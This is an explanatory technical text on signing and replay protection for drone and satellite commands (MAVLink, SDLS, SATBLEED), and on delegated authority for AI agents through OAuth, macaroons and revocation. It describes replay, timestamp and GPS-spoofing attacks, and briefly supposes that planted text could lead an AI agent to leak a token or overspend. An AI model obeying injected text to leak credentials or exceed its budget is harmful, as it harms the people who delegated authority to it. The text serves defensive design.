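When PX4 accepted these reports on every link, anyone who could reach the telemetry link could also report aircraft that did not exist. PX4's *ADS-B/FLARM/UTM Receivers* explains that an operator can set the drone to give a warning, hold position, return, land or terminate the flight in response to a predicted conflict with another aircraft. If the drone was set to land, a false report could therefore have the same effect as a forged landing order.

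Veara and colleagues showed a milder effect in a simulation of four drones that used unsigned Remote ID broadcasts to avoid each other. Reports of five nonexistent drones changed the paths of all four, but none collided and all completed their flights. When the simulated drones checked broadcasts with TESLA, they ignored ten nonexistent drones because the attacker had not registered keys for them with the trusted server.

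PX4 now accepts unsigned traffic reports only on a traffic receiver's link, which blocks forgeries over the telemetry radio. But the receiver relies on ADS-B, the position signals that aircraft broadcast without authentication. Someone who transmits a false ADS-B signal could still send PX4 a report of a nonexistent aircraft through that link. *ADS-B Auth* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes authenticating the aircraft broadcasts with TESLA and a certificate for each aircraft.

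Another weakness is that PX4 accepts unsigned heartbeats on every link. An operator can set the drone to return or land if the traffic receiver's heartbeats stop for three seconds. An attacker who forged those heartbeats could presumably hide the receiver's failure.

ArduPilot makes a broader exception for USB. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, USB connections bypass signing, so an owner who loses the passphrase can plug in a cable and set a new one. Ports that use MAVLink 1 are also unprotected.

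The USB exception can cover more links than an operator expects. Du reported that a simulated ArduPilot drone obeyed a forged order to return to its launch point. An ArduPilot developer explained that the simulator treats the port Du used as a USB connection, and that any link forwarded through it is also exempt. Du then tried a port that should enforce signing and reported that the drone still accepted false timestamps. The developers suspected a known software bug and were still investigating in October 2024.

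## How replayed and late commands are detected

A correct tag doesn't expire, so an order to land that the depot signs this morning will still pass the tag check next year. The drone therefore needs other evidence that a command is current. A command may arrive twice, for example if an attacker records an order to take off and sends it again that night. It may arrive once but late, if the attacker jams the order, keeps a copy and delivers it twenty minutes afterwards. It may also arrive once and on time but be based on facts that have since changed, for example if a crowd has just gathered at the landing site.

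Duplicates also occur without an attacker. If a drone carries out a command but its reply is lost, a MAVLink ground station sends the command again. The repeat is a new packet with a new timestamp and a new tag, so a replay check will not reject it. A MAVLink developer told Du that the protocol's messages are intended to be idempotent, meaning that carrying one out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. An order to fly to a set of coordinates is idempotent, but an order to fly 100 metres north is not, and neither is an order for fifty bearings. The workshop's purchasing agent should therefore number each order and keep the same number when it resends, so that the supplier can recognise the second copy.

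### Counters, timestamps and challenges

With a counter, the sender numbers its commands and includes the number in the data that the tag covers. The drone remembers the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything that isn't higher, so a recording of command 41 fails once the drone has accepted command 41. But a counter does not detect delay. An attacker who jams command 42 and keeps a copy can deliver it an hour later, as long as the drone has not accepted a higher-numbered command in the meantime.

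The counter must also be large enough never to repeat. MAVLink packets carry a sequence number, but it runs only from 0 to 255 before restarting, about once a second on a busy link. Du reported it as a flaw that drones accept any sequence number. The developers replied that the number is for detecting lost packets and they had never offered it as protection against replay.

A timestamp limits a command's age. The drone compares the time of signing with its own clock and rejects the command if the difference exceeds a set limit, called the acceptance window. This catches the order the attacker held back for an hour, but not a copy sent within the window. Designers therefore also require each timestamp to be later than the last, or add a nonce. A nonce is a value that the sender uses only once and the receiver remembers. MITRE's *MID-037*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for embedded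 devices, recommends timestamps both for rejecting old messages and as an addition to nonces. The drone's clock must be roughly right, and an attacker must not be able to change it.

Challenge-response requires a timer on the drone but no shared clock. The drone sends the ground station a new random number, and the ground station includes it in the signed command. The drone accepts the command only if the number matches and the command arrives within, for example, two seconds. It then discards the number. Nobody could have signed a command containing that number before the drone sent it, so the drone can detect both duplicates and late deliveries. The drawback is that each command requires an extra exchange over a two-way link. Near the depot this takes a fraction of a second, but a spacecraft at Mars would wait between about 6 and 45 minutes for the answer.

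| Check | Copy of an accepted command | First copy, delivered late | Prompt command, changed facts | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Caught | Missed, unless a later command has arrived | Missed | Memory that survives a restart |
| Timestamp and window | Caught only once the window has passed | Caught if older than the window | Missed | A trustworthy clock |
| Timestamp that must also rise | Caught | Caught if older than the window | Missed | A trustworthy clock and memory |
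| Challenge-response | Caught | Caught after the time limit | Missed | A two-way link and random numbers |

None of these checks can detect the crowd on the landing site, because the message contains no information about it. The drone or its operator has to look at the site again just before landing.

### MAVLink's timestamp rules

MAVLink combines a rising timestamp with a window. Each packet's timestamp must be at least 10 microseconds later than the previous one in the same stream. A stream is the set of packets with the same system, component and link numbers. The drone tracks each stream separately because a packet sent over Wi-Fi can overtake an earlier one on a slower telemetry radio. If the drone kept one record for both links, it would reject the slower packet.

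The link number also stops an attacker from recording a command on one channel and replaying it on another. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)*, the guide to the protocol's C library, gives the example of a disarm command replayed this way. The drone's channels share one table of streams, so the drone compares a command recorded from Wi-Fi with the latest Wi-Fi timestamp even if the recording arrives by radio.

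This arrangement sometimes rejects genuine commands. If an operator opens two ground station programs that reach the drone by different routes, both may pick the same link number. The drone then treats their packets as one stream with timestamps that jump back and forth, and it drops many correctly signed packets. The table also holds only 16 streams by default, and the library rejects any new stream once the table is full.

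A new stream has no previous timestamp, so the drone compares the first packet with its own time and rejects it if it is more than one minute behind. MAVLink's general guide to signing applies this limit only to new streams in one passage and to every packet in another. Suppose an attacker jams the link at noon, captures an order to change destination and delivers it at 12:10. The drone has accepted nothing later on that stream, so the order's timestamp is still higher than the last one accepted. The drone therefore accepts the ten-minute-old order if it applies the limit only to new streams, but should reject it if it applies the limit to every packet.

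Even the stricter version depends on how the drone keeps time. MAVLink's C library advances its clock by 10 microseconds for each message it sends, and also moves the clock forward when a valid message with a later timestamp arrives. A drone that sends 100 messages a second would send 60,000 during those ten minutes, which would advance the clock by only 0.6 seconds. Unless the flight software also supplies the real time, the order from noon will look less than a second old.

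MAVLink sets no limit on how far ahead a timestamp may be. If the tag is valid, the drone accepts the packet and moves its own time forward to match. Du's simulated drone accepted false timestamps, including one from 2015 and one from 2030. It should have rejected the one from 2015, but accepting the one from 2030 is consistent with the published rules.

### A PX4 drone that restarts in the past

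A drone also has to recover the time after a restart. If the operator pulls out a PX4 drone's battery, the drone usually falls back to the time when its key was last loaded.

In the earlier example of a key loaded in March, suppose the exact date was 2 March 2026, the attacker recorded several signed commands on 10 June, and the operator changes the battery on 14 July. If the drone has no battery-backed clock, the following can happen:

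1. The drone reads 2 March as its stored time. The file holds only the key and one timestamp, so the drone has also lost its record of each stream, and every stream counts as new.
2. The attacker sends a command recorded on 10 June. Its tag is valid and its timestamp is 100 days ahead of the drone's clock, so the drone accepts it and moves its clock to 10 June.
3. The attacker sends more recordings from that day in their original order. Each is later than the one before, so they pass too.
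4. The ground station's first signed packet arrives, dated 14 July. The drone moves its clock forward, and the June recordings are now too old for a new stream.

The danger therefore lasts until the drone regains the time. MAVLink's library restores it when a genuine signed packet arrives, as in step 4. Ground stations usually send a heartbeat about once a second, so the danger may last only a few seconds if the ground station is already running. It lasts longer if the operator switches the drone on first, or if the attacker jams the ground station.

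GPS may close the gap sooner. Under MAVLink's rules, a system without a battery-backed clock should take the time from GPS once it has a fix, if that time is later than the stored one. PX4's signing instructions do not mention this step. If PX4 follows the rule, the June recordings stop working at the first fix. That would probably rule out replaying a takeoff command, because automatic takeoff normally requires a fix. Commands that work without a fix, such as a change of settings, could still be replayed in the short time before it. If PX4 does not follow the rule, all the recordings remain usable until a genuine packet arrives.

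The most direct remedy is for the flight software to save the time more often. MAVLink recommends doing so at least once a minute. It also suggests storing two values, overwriting the smaller and reading the larger, to prevent conflicts between reading and writing.

Saving once a minute still leaves up to a minute unrecorded. To cover that gap, *SigningChannel.h* in the source code of QGroundControl, a ground station program, adds 60 seconds to the saved time after a restart. According to a comment in the file, this matches ArduPilot. The extra minute moves the clock past any packet sent before the restart. It can also leave the clock up to a minute fast, but genuine packets still pass because MAVLink allows a new stream to be a minute behind. The extra minute would not help PX4, whose stored time in this example is more than four months old.

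PX4 operators can also take steps themselves to guard against replayed commands. An orderly shutdown before disconnecting the battery writes the current time to the card. Loading a new key also updates the stored time, and it makes every recorded command signed with the old key useless. A battery-backed clock would help if the flight software reads it at start-up.

### When the time itself is false

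Taking the time from GPS introduces another risk, because an attacker can transmit false GPS signals. *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol* (Colton, Oracevic and Dilek, 2025) describes an attack on message signing that manipulates GPS time and does not require the drone's secret key. The researchers tested the attack in simulation and on hardware.

MAVLink takes the later of the GPS time and the stored time, so a false GPS signal cannot move the drone's clock back past the stored value, but it can move the clock forward. If the clock moves to next year, the drone will reject the first packet of any new stream from the ground station as too old. The ground station may then receive the drone's signed telemetry and move its own clock forward, as MAVLink's rules require. The link works again, but every command now carries next year's date. An attacker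 who records these commands can wait for a technician to correct both clocks and then replay them. The drone will treat them as new until next year, unless the technician also changes the key.

A drone can reduce this risk by checking satellite time against other sources. *Detecting GNSS misbehavior leveraging secure heterogeneous time sources* (2023) proposes comparing satellite time with the device's own clock and external time sources. (GNSS means GPS and similar systems.) This is useful even if the satellite signals are authenticated, because an attacker can still record or relay a genuine signal. The comparison detects only attacks that shift the time. A false position with the correct time could still mislead the drone's navigation, but it would not affect the check on commands.

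### Counters between ground and spacecraft

Spacecraft operators often use counters, which work without an accurate clock on board. The Space Data Link Security protocol (SDLS) protects the frames, or units of data, that carry commands and telemetry over a space link. It was developed by the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), whose members include NASA and the European and Chinese space agencies. The basic versions in CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) authenticate command frames and use authenticated encryption for telemetry frames.

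To prevent replay, each frame carries a sequence number that the MAC covers. The spacecraft stores the last number it accepted and a window, the largest jump it allows. If the stored number is 5,000 and the window is 100, the spacecraft accepts frames 5,001 to 5,100 and rejects everything else. If radio noise destroys frames 5,001 to 5,010, frame 5,011 still passes. The spacecraft then stores 5,011 and will reject the ten missing frames, even if someone recorded them and sends them later.

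This window counts frames, not seconds, so it does not limit a command's age. A satellite in low orbit is within range of a ground station for only a few minutes at a time. If the satellite misses the last command of a pass, an attacker could send it a recording of that command hours later from another point under its orbit. The satellite would accept the recording if the ground station had sent nothing since.

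The upper limit guards against mistakes on the ground. If faulty software jumped to the highest possible number and the spacecraft accepted it, no later command could have a higher one.

The operators' counter can fall behind the spacecraft's or get ahead of it. If operators switch to a backup computer with an old copy of the counter, the spacecraft rejects their commands as replays. If they send 150 frames while the spacecraft's receiver is off, the spacecraft rejects their next frame, number 5,151, because it is beyond the window, and each further frame they send increases the gap.

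Operators usually fix this by finding out the spacecraft's last accepted number and setting their own counter just above it. An extension to SDLS also includes commands for reading and setting the spacecraft's counter, but these need a separate channel whose key and counter still work. After the correction, an attacker who recorded any of the 150 missed frames can replay each one until the genuine count passes its number. Changing the key at the same time removes this risk.

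### Replay protection in commercial satellite radios

In *SATBLEED*, Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) examined three radios sold for small satellites that include some protection against unauthorised commands: GomSpace's NanoCom AX100, Endurosat's UHF II and the open-source SatNOGS-COMMS. They inspected the hardware, reverse-engineered the software and tested some of it with unusual inputs.

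The AX100 radio can require a MAC, but it has no replay protection for commands that change its own settings. An attacker who records several genuine changes could replay them in a harmful combination and leave the operator unable to command the satellite. A longer key would not help, because the recorded commands already carry valid MACs. Planta and colleagues inferred this attack from the design and did not demonstrate it. The operator could add replay protection in other software on the satellite, but that would not cover commands that the radio handles itself.

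SatNOGS-COMMS has a more basic weakness, because the sender attaches the same secret to every command. The radio hashes the secret and compares the result with a stored value, so someone who overhears one command can attach its secret to any other. Adding a counter would not fix this, because the secret does not depend on the rest of the message and the attacker could set the counter to any value. The attacker could not install new software, though, because the radio verifies updates cryptographically.

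Both systems also use authentication tags of only 32 bits. Planta and colleagues estimate that an attacker sending 50 megabits a second could forge a tag in under ten hours. At 9.6 kilobits a second, the same number of attempts would take about six years of continuous transmission, so the risk is mainly on fast links. The risk increases if a constellation shares one key, because the attacker can spread the guesses across many satellites.

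Planta and colleagues list no replay or authentication flaw in the UHF II's radio link, which is encrypted. They did find that the UHF II accepts unsigned software updates from other equipment on the satellite.

The SATBLEED flaw affects GomSpace's ground station, which uses the same radio module as the satellite. The module answers the same requests in both places, including a request for the key that authenticates commands. An attacker who imitates a satellite can therefore obtain the key from the ground station. Counters and timestamps then cannot protect against this attacker, who can create new commands with current values.

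Planta and colleagues inferred from public recordings of satellite signals that 28 of 64 active missions with this radio are vulnerable. They did not test any satellite in orbit. They describe 28 as a lower bound because they excluded missions whose signals were encrypted or compressed. But the estimate assumes that missions use GomSpace's own ground equipment and software equivalent to the April 2025 version, so the true number could be lower. GomSpace and Endurosat acknowledged the flaws and plan to address them in their next generation of radios. GomSpace also plans fixes for some current models. Satellites already in orbit are harder to protect because a faulty update to the radio could end contact permanently.

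### How wide to make the window

Planta and colleagues suggest making a satellite's thruster commands valid only once or only during a set period. The right length for that period depends on the link and the command.

A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres during MAVLink's one-minute window, so an order to descend that was safe over a field could take effect over a road. A two-second window reduces the distance to 30 metres, but the drone will reject a genuine command that a slow radio delays by three seconds. The ground station can resend the command with a new timestamp, which loses little time if such delays are occasional but fails if every command takes three seconds. MITRE notes that an attacker may cause the same problem by slowing delivery.

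Packets that arrive out of order require a similar compromise. UDP, a common way of sending data over the internet, does not guarantee order, and MAVLink requires timestamps to rise, so the drone drops any packet that arrives after one sent later. In the ArduPilot forum thread *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order*, a user raised a proposal to accept packets up to ten seconds out of date. Another participant thought reordering would be fine on wired or highly secure links, but preferred to keep discarding such packets on ordinary radio links. In any case, messages that must arrive should be acknowledged and, if lost, resent.

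Accepting late packets would also require more memory, because the drone would have to remember which packets it had accepted in the past ten seconds. Otherwise, an attacker could resend a copy of one within that time. IPsec, a protocol that protects internet traffic, keeps a similar record of recent packets, so it can accept a delayed packet once and reject a copy.

An operator can set different time limits for different commands. An order to hold position is usually harmless if it arrives thirty seconds late, while an order to start the motors or release a parcel needs a much shorter limit. The operator can measure the link's normal delay and set the limit for dangerous commands slightly above it. If the normal delay is already too long for a command to be safe, the drone should not accept that command over the link.

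## What an authority token permits, to whom, and how it is passed on

A command can be genuine and recent and still exceed its sender's authority. An authority token gives the verifier something to compare the command with. The workshop manager might issue this one to the purchasing agent:

| Field | Value | What the supplier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The workshop manager | The signature matches the manager's public key |
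| Holder | The purchasing agent, identified by its own public key | The request comes from that agent |
| Target | The ordering services of suppliers A and B | It is one of the two |
| Permitted actions | See prices and order motors and bearings | The request is for one of these |
| Limits | €400 an order, €2,000 in total | The price, and the sum of earlier orders |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 | The date has not passed |
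| Right to delegate | Yes, with the same or tighter limits | Any token the agent has passed on is no broader than this one |

The manager's signature covers every field, so nobody can join the limits of one token to the expiry date of another.

Without the €2,000 limit on total spending, the agent could spend €20,000 within the rules by placing fifty orders of €400. But the total is harder to enforce than the €400 limit on each order, which a supplier can check by looking at that order alone. To check the total, a supplier needs a record of earlier orders, and it can't see those placed with the other supplier. The agent could therefore spend €2,000 with each.

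### Access lists and capabilities

The drone in the first section stored a table of the commands each party could give. This table is an access list, which the verifier keeps. The purchasing agent's token is a capability, which the holder carries and presents. The difference is like that between a guest list at the door and a ticket.

An access list lets the drone's operator see every party with access and remove one by deleting a line. But a supplier with thousands of customers would need a line for each customer's agents, and an agent could not hand part of its work to another agent until someone edited the list.

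With a capability, the supplier needs only the manager's public key and may not know of the agent before its first order. But nobody has a complete record of who holds copies of a token, which makes it harder to withdraw. Many services combine the two methods. For example, a supplier might keep a list of the customers whose tokens it accepts and let each customer decide what its agents may buy.

### What a thief gains

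A bearer token works for whoever presents it. An unlisted web link, for example, opens a shared document for anyone who has the address. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) attributes the popularity of bearer tokens to their simplicity and ease of adoption. They also work for people without an account, such as a first-time visitor filling a shopping cart.

If the purchasing agent's token were a bearer token, a thief who copied it from a log file or an email could spend up to €2,000 with each supplier until it expired or someone withdrew it.

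Proof of possession makes a copied token useless by itself. The token contains the agent's public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The supplier checks the manager's signature on the token, then uses the public key in the token to check the signature on the request. A thief with only the token can read it but can't sign a valid request.

The supplier still needs to check that a request isn't a replay of an old one, and someone who takes over the agent's computer can still make it sign new requests.

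Proof of possession is particularly useful for AI agents because planted text might lead the model to repeat a token it has seen. If a separate module holds the private key, the model can leak the token but not the key needed to use it. OAuth, the permission system that many websites use, has had a standard method for this, called DPoP, since 2023, but it is optional. Bearer tokens therefore still need careful handling. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September to help organisations avoid exposing identity and access tokens to attackers.

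### OAuth access tokens and scopes

OAuth 2.0 lets one service use another on a person's behalf without learning that person's password. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. In outline, it works like this:

1. The calendar sends the user to the airline's authorisation server, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The user logs in to that server and approves the request.
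3. The server issues an access token to the calendar.
4. The calendar presents the token to the airline's booking system, which checks it and returns the itinerary.

The permissions are called scopes, which are short pieces of text, such as "itinerary.read". Each service decides what its own scopes mean. The token usually has an expiry time and can keep working after the user goes offline, which is convenient for an agent that runs overnight.

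Scopes can grant more than a client needs. Suppose the purchasing agent needs to read prices at supplier A and place orders at supplier B. If it requests one token with both scopes for both suppliers, it can read prices and place orders at either. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this the Cartesian product of the scopes and the target services, and advises clients to be careful about how much they request. Two separate tokens would give the agent only the two permissions it needs.

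### Recording who acts for whom

An order often passes through several services. The supplier's web shop receives the agent's order and must ask the warehouse to reserve the stock. If the shop forwarded the agent's bearer token, the warehouse could use that token to place orders in the workshop's name.

Jones and colleagues' standard for token exchange avoids this. The shop identifies itself to the authorisation server, presents the agent's token and requests one for the warehouse. The server checks its own policy and issues a new token, which can be limited to reserving stock. In the standard's main example, the new token expires after one minute.

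The new token can describe the parties in two ways. With impersonation, it names only the manager, so the warehouse cannot distinguish the shop from the manager. With delegation, it names the manager as the subject and the shop as the "actor", the party now using the manager's authority. A delegation token can also list the purchasing agent as an earlier actor. If an order is disputed, this record would help the workshop find out which program did what.

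Under the standard, the list of earlier actors is for information only, so the warehouse may not use it to decide whether to accept a request. That decision depends on the token's main fields and the current actor. So if the manager has forbidden the purchasing agent to buy motors, the authorisation server has to carry that restriction into the new token. The standard lets the server issue a narrower token but leaves the details to the server's own policy.

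A token can also name the parties who may act for its subject, in a field called "may_act". The authorisation server can check this field before it allows an exchange. It should also check who is making the request, since otherwise a thief could trade one stolen token for several others.

Services use these fields in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a common format because existing standards allow inconsistent records of who is acting for whom.

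### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server each time someone narrows a token. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons so that the holder can narrow one without that call. A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a MAC that protects the list.

Suppose a user has an account with a service that sells flights and hotel rooms, with an account limit of €5,000. The user asks a planning agent to arrange a trip for at most €1,000, and the planning agent asks a booking agent to buy a flight for at most €600. In the table, HMAC(key, text) means a MAC computed from the text with that key:

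| Who adds the text | Text | New tag |
|---|---|---|
| Travel service | Token 8f31 | A = HMAC(service's secret key, text) |
| User | Price at most €1,000 | B = HMAC(A, text) |
| Planning agent | Price at most €600 | C = HMAC(B, text) |
| Planning agent | Flights only | D = HMAC(C, text) |

Each tag is the key used to compute the next one. The macaroon contains all the text so far but only the latest tag, so the planning agent receives the first two lines and tag B. It adds two restrictions and gives the booking agent all four lines and tag D.

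Suppose the booking agent now tries to buy a €900 flight. To delete the €600 restriction, it would have to compute a new tag for "Flights only" with tag B as the key, but it has only tag D and can't work backwards from a MAC to the key that produced it. It can add "Price at most €5,000" using only tag D, but the travel service requires every restriction to hold, so the €600 limit still applies.

To check a request, the travel service recomputes tags A to D from the text, starting with its secret key. If the last tag matches, the service compares the request with each restriction. It needs no record of the booking agent, and neither agent had to contact it to narrow the token.

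This protects the user only if the planning agent adds the restrictions. If it passes on its own macaroon unchanged, the booking agent gets the full €1,000 limit. A thief who copies the booking agent's macaroon can buy flights for up to €600 each, although a further restriction could tie the macaroon to one network address.

Macaroons can also require approval from a third party. The planning agent could add a caveat requiring the booking agent to get fresh proof from another service, such as proof that the user is still logged in. The travel service then refuses any request without this proof.

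Only the service with the secret key can check a macaroon, which is the main technical disadvantage. An airline that received one from the travel service's customer could not verify it. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this and outline a version with public keys. López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, formally defines what it means for a macaroon to be secure and gives several ways to build one.

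### Two agents and one budget

The planning agent also needs to book a hotel. It makes a second macaroon from its own, limited to hotels and €600, and gives it to another booking agent. The first booking agent buys a flight for €550, and the second books a room for €580. Each price is within both that agent's limit and the user's €1,000 limit, but the total is €1,130.

The travel service finds nothing wrong because it checks each request separately against the restrictions. "Price at most €1,000" limits each purchase, whatever the user meant by it, so even one agent could overspend by buying two flights.

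The planning agent could instead split the money, with €600 for the flight and €400 for the hotel, and make each macaroon valid for one purchase. This works if the agent is careful, but the cryptography does not limit the total. Planted text might cause the agent to make ten valid macaroons for €600 each.

A shared running total is safer. All the macaroons in this example begin with "Token 8f31", and no holder can remove that line, so the travel service can count every purchase against the same €1,000. After the flight, €450 remains, and the service refuses the €580 room. The service must check the balance and deduct the price in a single step. Otherwise, if both requests arrive together, it could read a balance of €1,000 twice before deducting anything and approve both.

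If the flight and the room come from different companies, neither can see the other's sales, so a party that both use, such as the payment provider, has to keep the total. Alternatively, the user could add a third-party caveat that requires a separate budget service to approve each purchase. Either way, the agents can't buy anything while whichever party keeps the total is unreachable.

### Tokens designed for AI agents

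South and colleagues propose adapting OAuth and OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that handles logins, so that services can recognise an AI agent and the person behind it. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation token. A service that receives a request from the agent then checks three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person and is the same kind that websites already use for logins.
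- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token sets out what the agent may do for the user, and until when. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, so nobody can attach the permission to a different agent.

A description of an agent's limitations can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues imagine an agent that makes diagnoses for a doctor through an online medical portal. The agent can read only text, but it logs in with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as able to use every record. The agent misses a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. An ID token that listed the limitation would let the portal request a human review.

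In this proposal users sign the delegation token themselves, whereas in ordinary OAuth the authorisation server issues the token. A user's signature is better evidence that they knowingly granted the permission, but users then need a safe place to keep a signing key.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies signed delegation to shopping through signed records called mandates. If the workshop manager is present, the supplier signs a cart listing the exact goods and price, and the manager signs it too. This cart mandate works much like a signed command. If the manager is away, the agent relies on an intent mandate that the manager signed beforehand, with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. This is closer to an authority token. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether a person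 was present.

A cart mandate is strong evidence in a dispute because both sides have signed it. An intent mandate leaves more to the agent. It can include a limit that a supplier's software can check, such as "at most €400", along with a requirement that no fixed rule can check, such as "a reliable motor".

In October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its blog series on agent identity, authentication and authorisation. The post argues that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Sharing credentials makes it unclear who did what, which is a particular problem in finance and healthcare. An agent that logs in with the manager's password would not meet this requirement, even if it never misbehaved.

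These mechanisms are at different stages of development. OAuth access tokens and scopes are widely used, and token exchange is a published standard that services can choose to adopt. Macaroons exist in working software, including a version from the cloud company Fly.io, but Madden (2024) notes that they have no formal standard and that developers don't much like the library that serves as an unofficial standard. South and colleagues' delegation token is a proposal. Google's protocol is a published specification, and the NIST tenets are advice. In a paper for the OpenID Foundation, lead editor South (2025) likewise separates the tools available for securing today's agents from longer-term questions, including delegated authority for highly autonomous agents.

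### Are scopes too coarse for open-ended tasks?

Suppose the manager tells the agent to get the workshop's broken grinder running by Friday. The agent might need to buy a motor, download a manual or hire a technician, and nobody knows which when the manager issues the token. A scope such as "orders.write" is too broad because it permits any order, and too narrow because it doesn't cover hiring the technician. Security engineers normally follow the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, but that is difficult if the agent's actions are unpredictable. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) raises this problem as an open question.

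South and colleagues largely accept the objection. They distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting its resources, such as files, accounts and tools. Formal permission languages work well for resources, because a computer can list them, but badly for open-ended tasks. The rules can also become very long, and each new system tends to need its own version.

More detailed permissions solve part of the problem. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets a client request permission for something as specific as paying a stated amount to a named merchant. This would express the €400 limit, but the manager would still have to anticipate the technician's involvement.

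The agent can also ask for approval when it reaches an action that the rules neither allow nor forbid, so the manager doesn't have to foresee every case. But people who receive many requests start approving them without reading them, and the agent may misjudge which actions are important enough to ask about.

The manager could also write the rules in plain language and let the AI model interpret them. This suits vague tasks, but a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and an attacker may trick the model. South and colleagues conclude that such rules are not reliable enough on their own.

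Their preferred approach combines these methods. A user might write that the agent may read and change the folders for "projectAlpha" but may not open financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal list that blocks, for example, "financials2023". The user corrects and approves the list, and ordinary software enforces it. The agent can choose its own steps, but it cannot open a blocked folder even if a prompt injection succeeds.

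The translation is the weak point. If the financial records are in a folder called "Q3 planning", the model may leave the folder accessible, and a user who skims the list may not notice. South and colleagues leave testing such translations to future work. For the grinder, the manager could keep the two suppliers and the €400 limit as fixed rules and have the agent ask before it hires anyone.

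## Expiry and revocation of tokens

The purchasing agent's token runs until 31 December. If the workshop manager learns in October that someone has copied it, or decides to use a different agent, the suppliers must stop accepting it more than two months early. The signature stays valid after the manager withdraws the token, so suppliers can't tell from the signature that they should stop.

The exposure window is the time during which verifiers still accept a credential that should no longer work. It has two parts:

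exposure window = detection delay + shut-off time

The detection delay runs from the theft or other event that made the token unsafe until someone notices and orders the revocation. The shut-off time runs from that order until every verifier rejects the token. If the manager is only switching agents, there is nothing to detect, so the shut-off time is the whole window.

### What OAuth's revocation request guarantees

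Besides the access token, an OAuth authorisation server often issues a longer-lived refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for cancelling either kind. The program holding the token sends it to the server, which checks that the token was issued to that program and then invalidates it.

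OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation (RFC 7009) requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, revoking the refresh token prevents renewal, but the current access token works until it expires. Even if a server can revoke both, the revocation may take time to reach its other machines.

A supplier can check the signature and expiry date of a self-contained access token without contacting the authorisation server. It therefore never learns that a token has been revoked unless it has a separate connection to that server, which the standard does not define. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as an alternative.

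A success reply doesn't prove that a token has been revoked, because the server sends the same reply for a token it doesn't recognise. If a program accidentally cuts off the last character of the token it wants to revoke, it may receive a success reply while the real token keeps working. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program must assume the token still exists.

A revocation request is meant for cleaning up after a user logs out or uninstalls a program, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that it is not meant to counter token theft. The program that received the token also has to send the request. A manager who no longer trusts an agent can't rely on it to cancel its own token, and has to withdraw the permission through whatever controls the authorisation server offers. The manager should also remove the agent's registration, because *Identity Management for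 Agentic AI* (South, 2025) warns that an agent may otherwise keep its registration and trust relationships after losing its credentials.

### Shut-off time for each method

Short token lifetimes allow revocation without a message to the suppliers. The issuer gives each token a lifetime L, the agent renews it when it expires, and the issuer revokes it by refusing the next renewal. The token keeps working until it expires, which takes almost L if the manager revokes the authority just after a renewal, and almost no time if the next renewal is about to happen. The shut-off time is therefore at most L, and averages L/2 if revocations come at random moments. A supplier whose clock is a minute slow will accept the token for an extra minute.

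In a status query, the supplier asks the issuer about a token before acting on it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this exchange for OAuth, where the issuer is called the authorisation server. The supplier must identify itself, so that strangers can't use the service to test guessed tokens. The server then makes every check that applies, including the signature, the dates, any revocation and whether the token is valid at this supplier. It reports whether the token is active, and should give no reason if it is not.

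A supplier that checks a token with the issuer before every action has a shut-off time of one network exchange plus any delay inside the issuer's systems. To save traffic, a supplier may reuse a reply for a time C, but a revoked token can then work for up to C longer. Richer allows this only until the token expires, and notes that highly sensitive services can choose not to reuse replies.

Certification authorities have long published revocation lists for certificates, and an issuer can do the same for tokens. The issuer publishes a signed list at intervals of P, and each supplier downloads the latest list at intervals of F. The longest shut-off time is P + F, which occurs when the manager revokes a token just after one list appears and the supplier downloads that list just before the next one replaces it. Hourly lists with hourly downloads can therefore leave a revoked token working for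 two hours. Suppliers need no connection between downloads. The issuer can drop each entry once its token has expired, so shorter lifetimes also keep the list short.

The issuer can instead push a notice to every supplier as soon as it revokes a token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a protocol for sending such notices about security events, and South describes the result as near-real-time. The shut-off time is normally the time the notice takes to arrive. But if a notice gets lost, the token works until it expires, and a supplier that receives nothing can't tell whether there were no revocations or the connection has failed. Regular test messages would reveal a broken connection.

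An issuer can cancel a whole generation of tokens by raising an epoch number. Each token carries the number of the epoch in which the issuer signed it. When the issuer moves from epoch 7 to epoch 8, suppliers refuse every token numbered 7 or lower. This is useful when the manager knows that some tokens have leaked but not which ones. The new number has to reach suppliers by query, download or notice, so the shut-off time depends on which of these the issuer uses. One number can replace a list of thousands of revoked tokens, but every honest agent then needs a new token at once. An issuer that signs 100 tokens a second would take 100 seconds to serve 10,000 agents.

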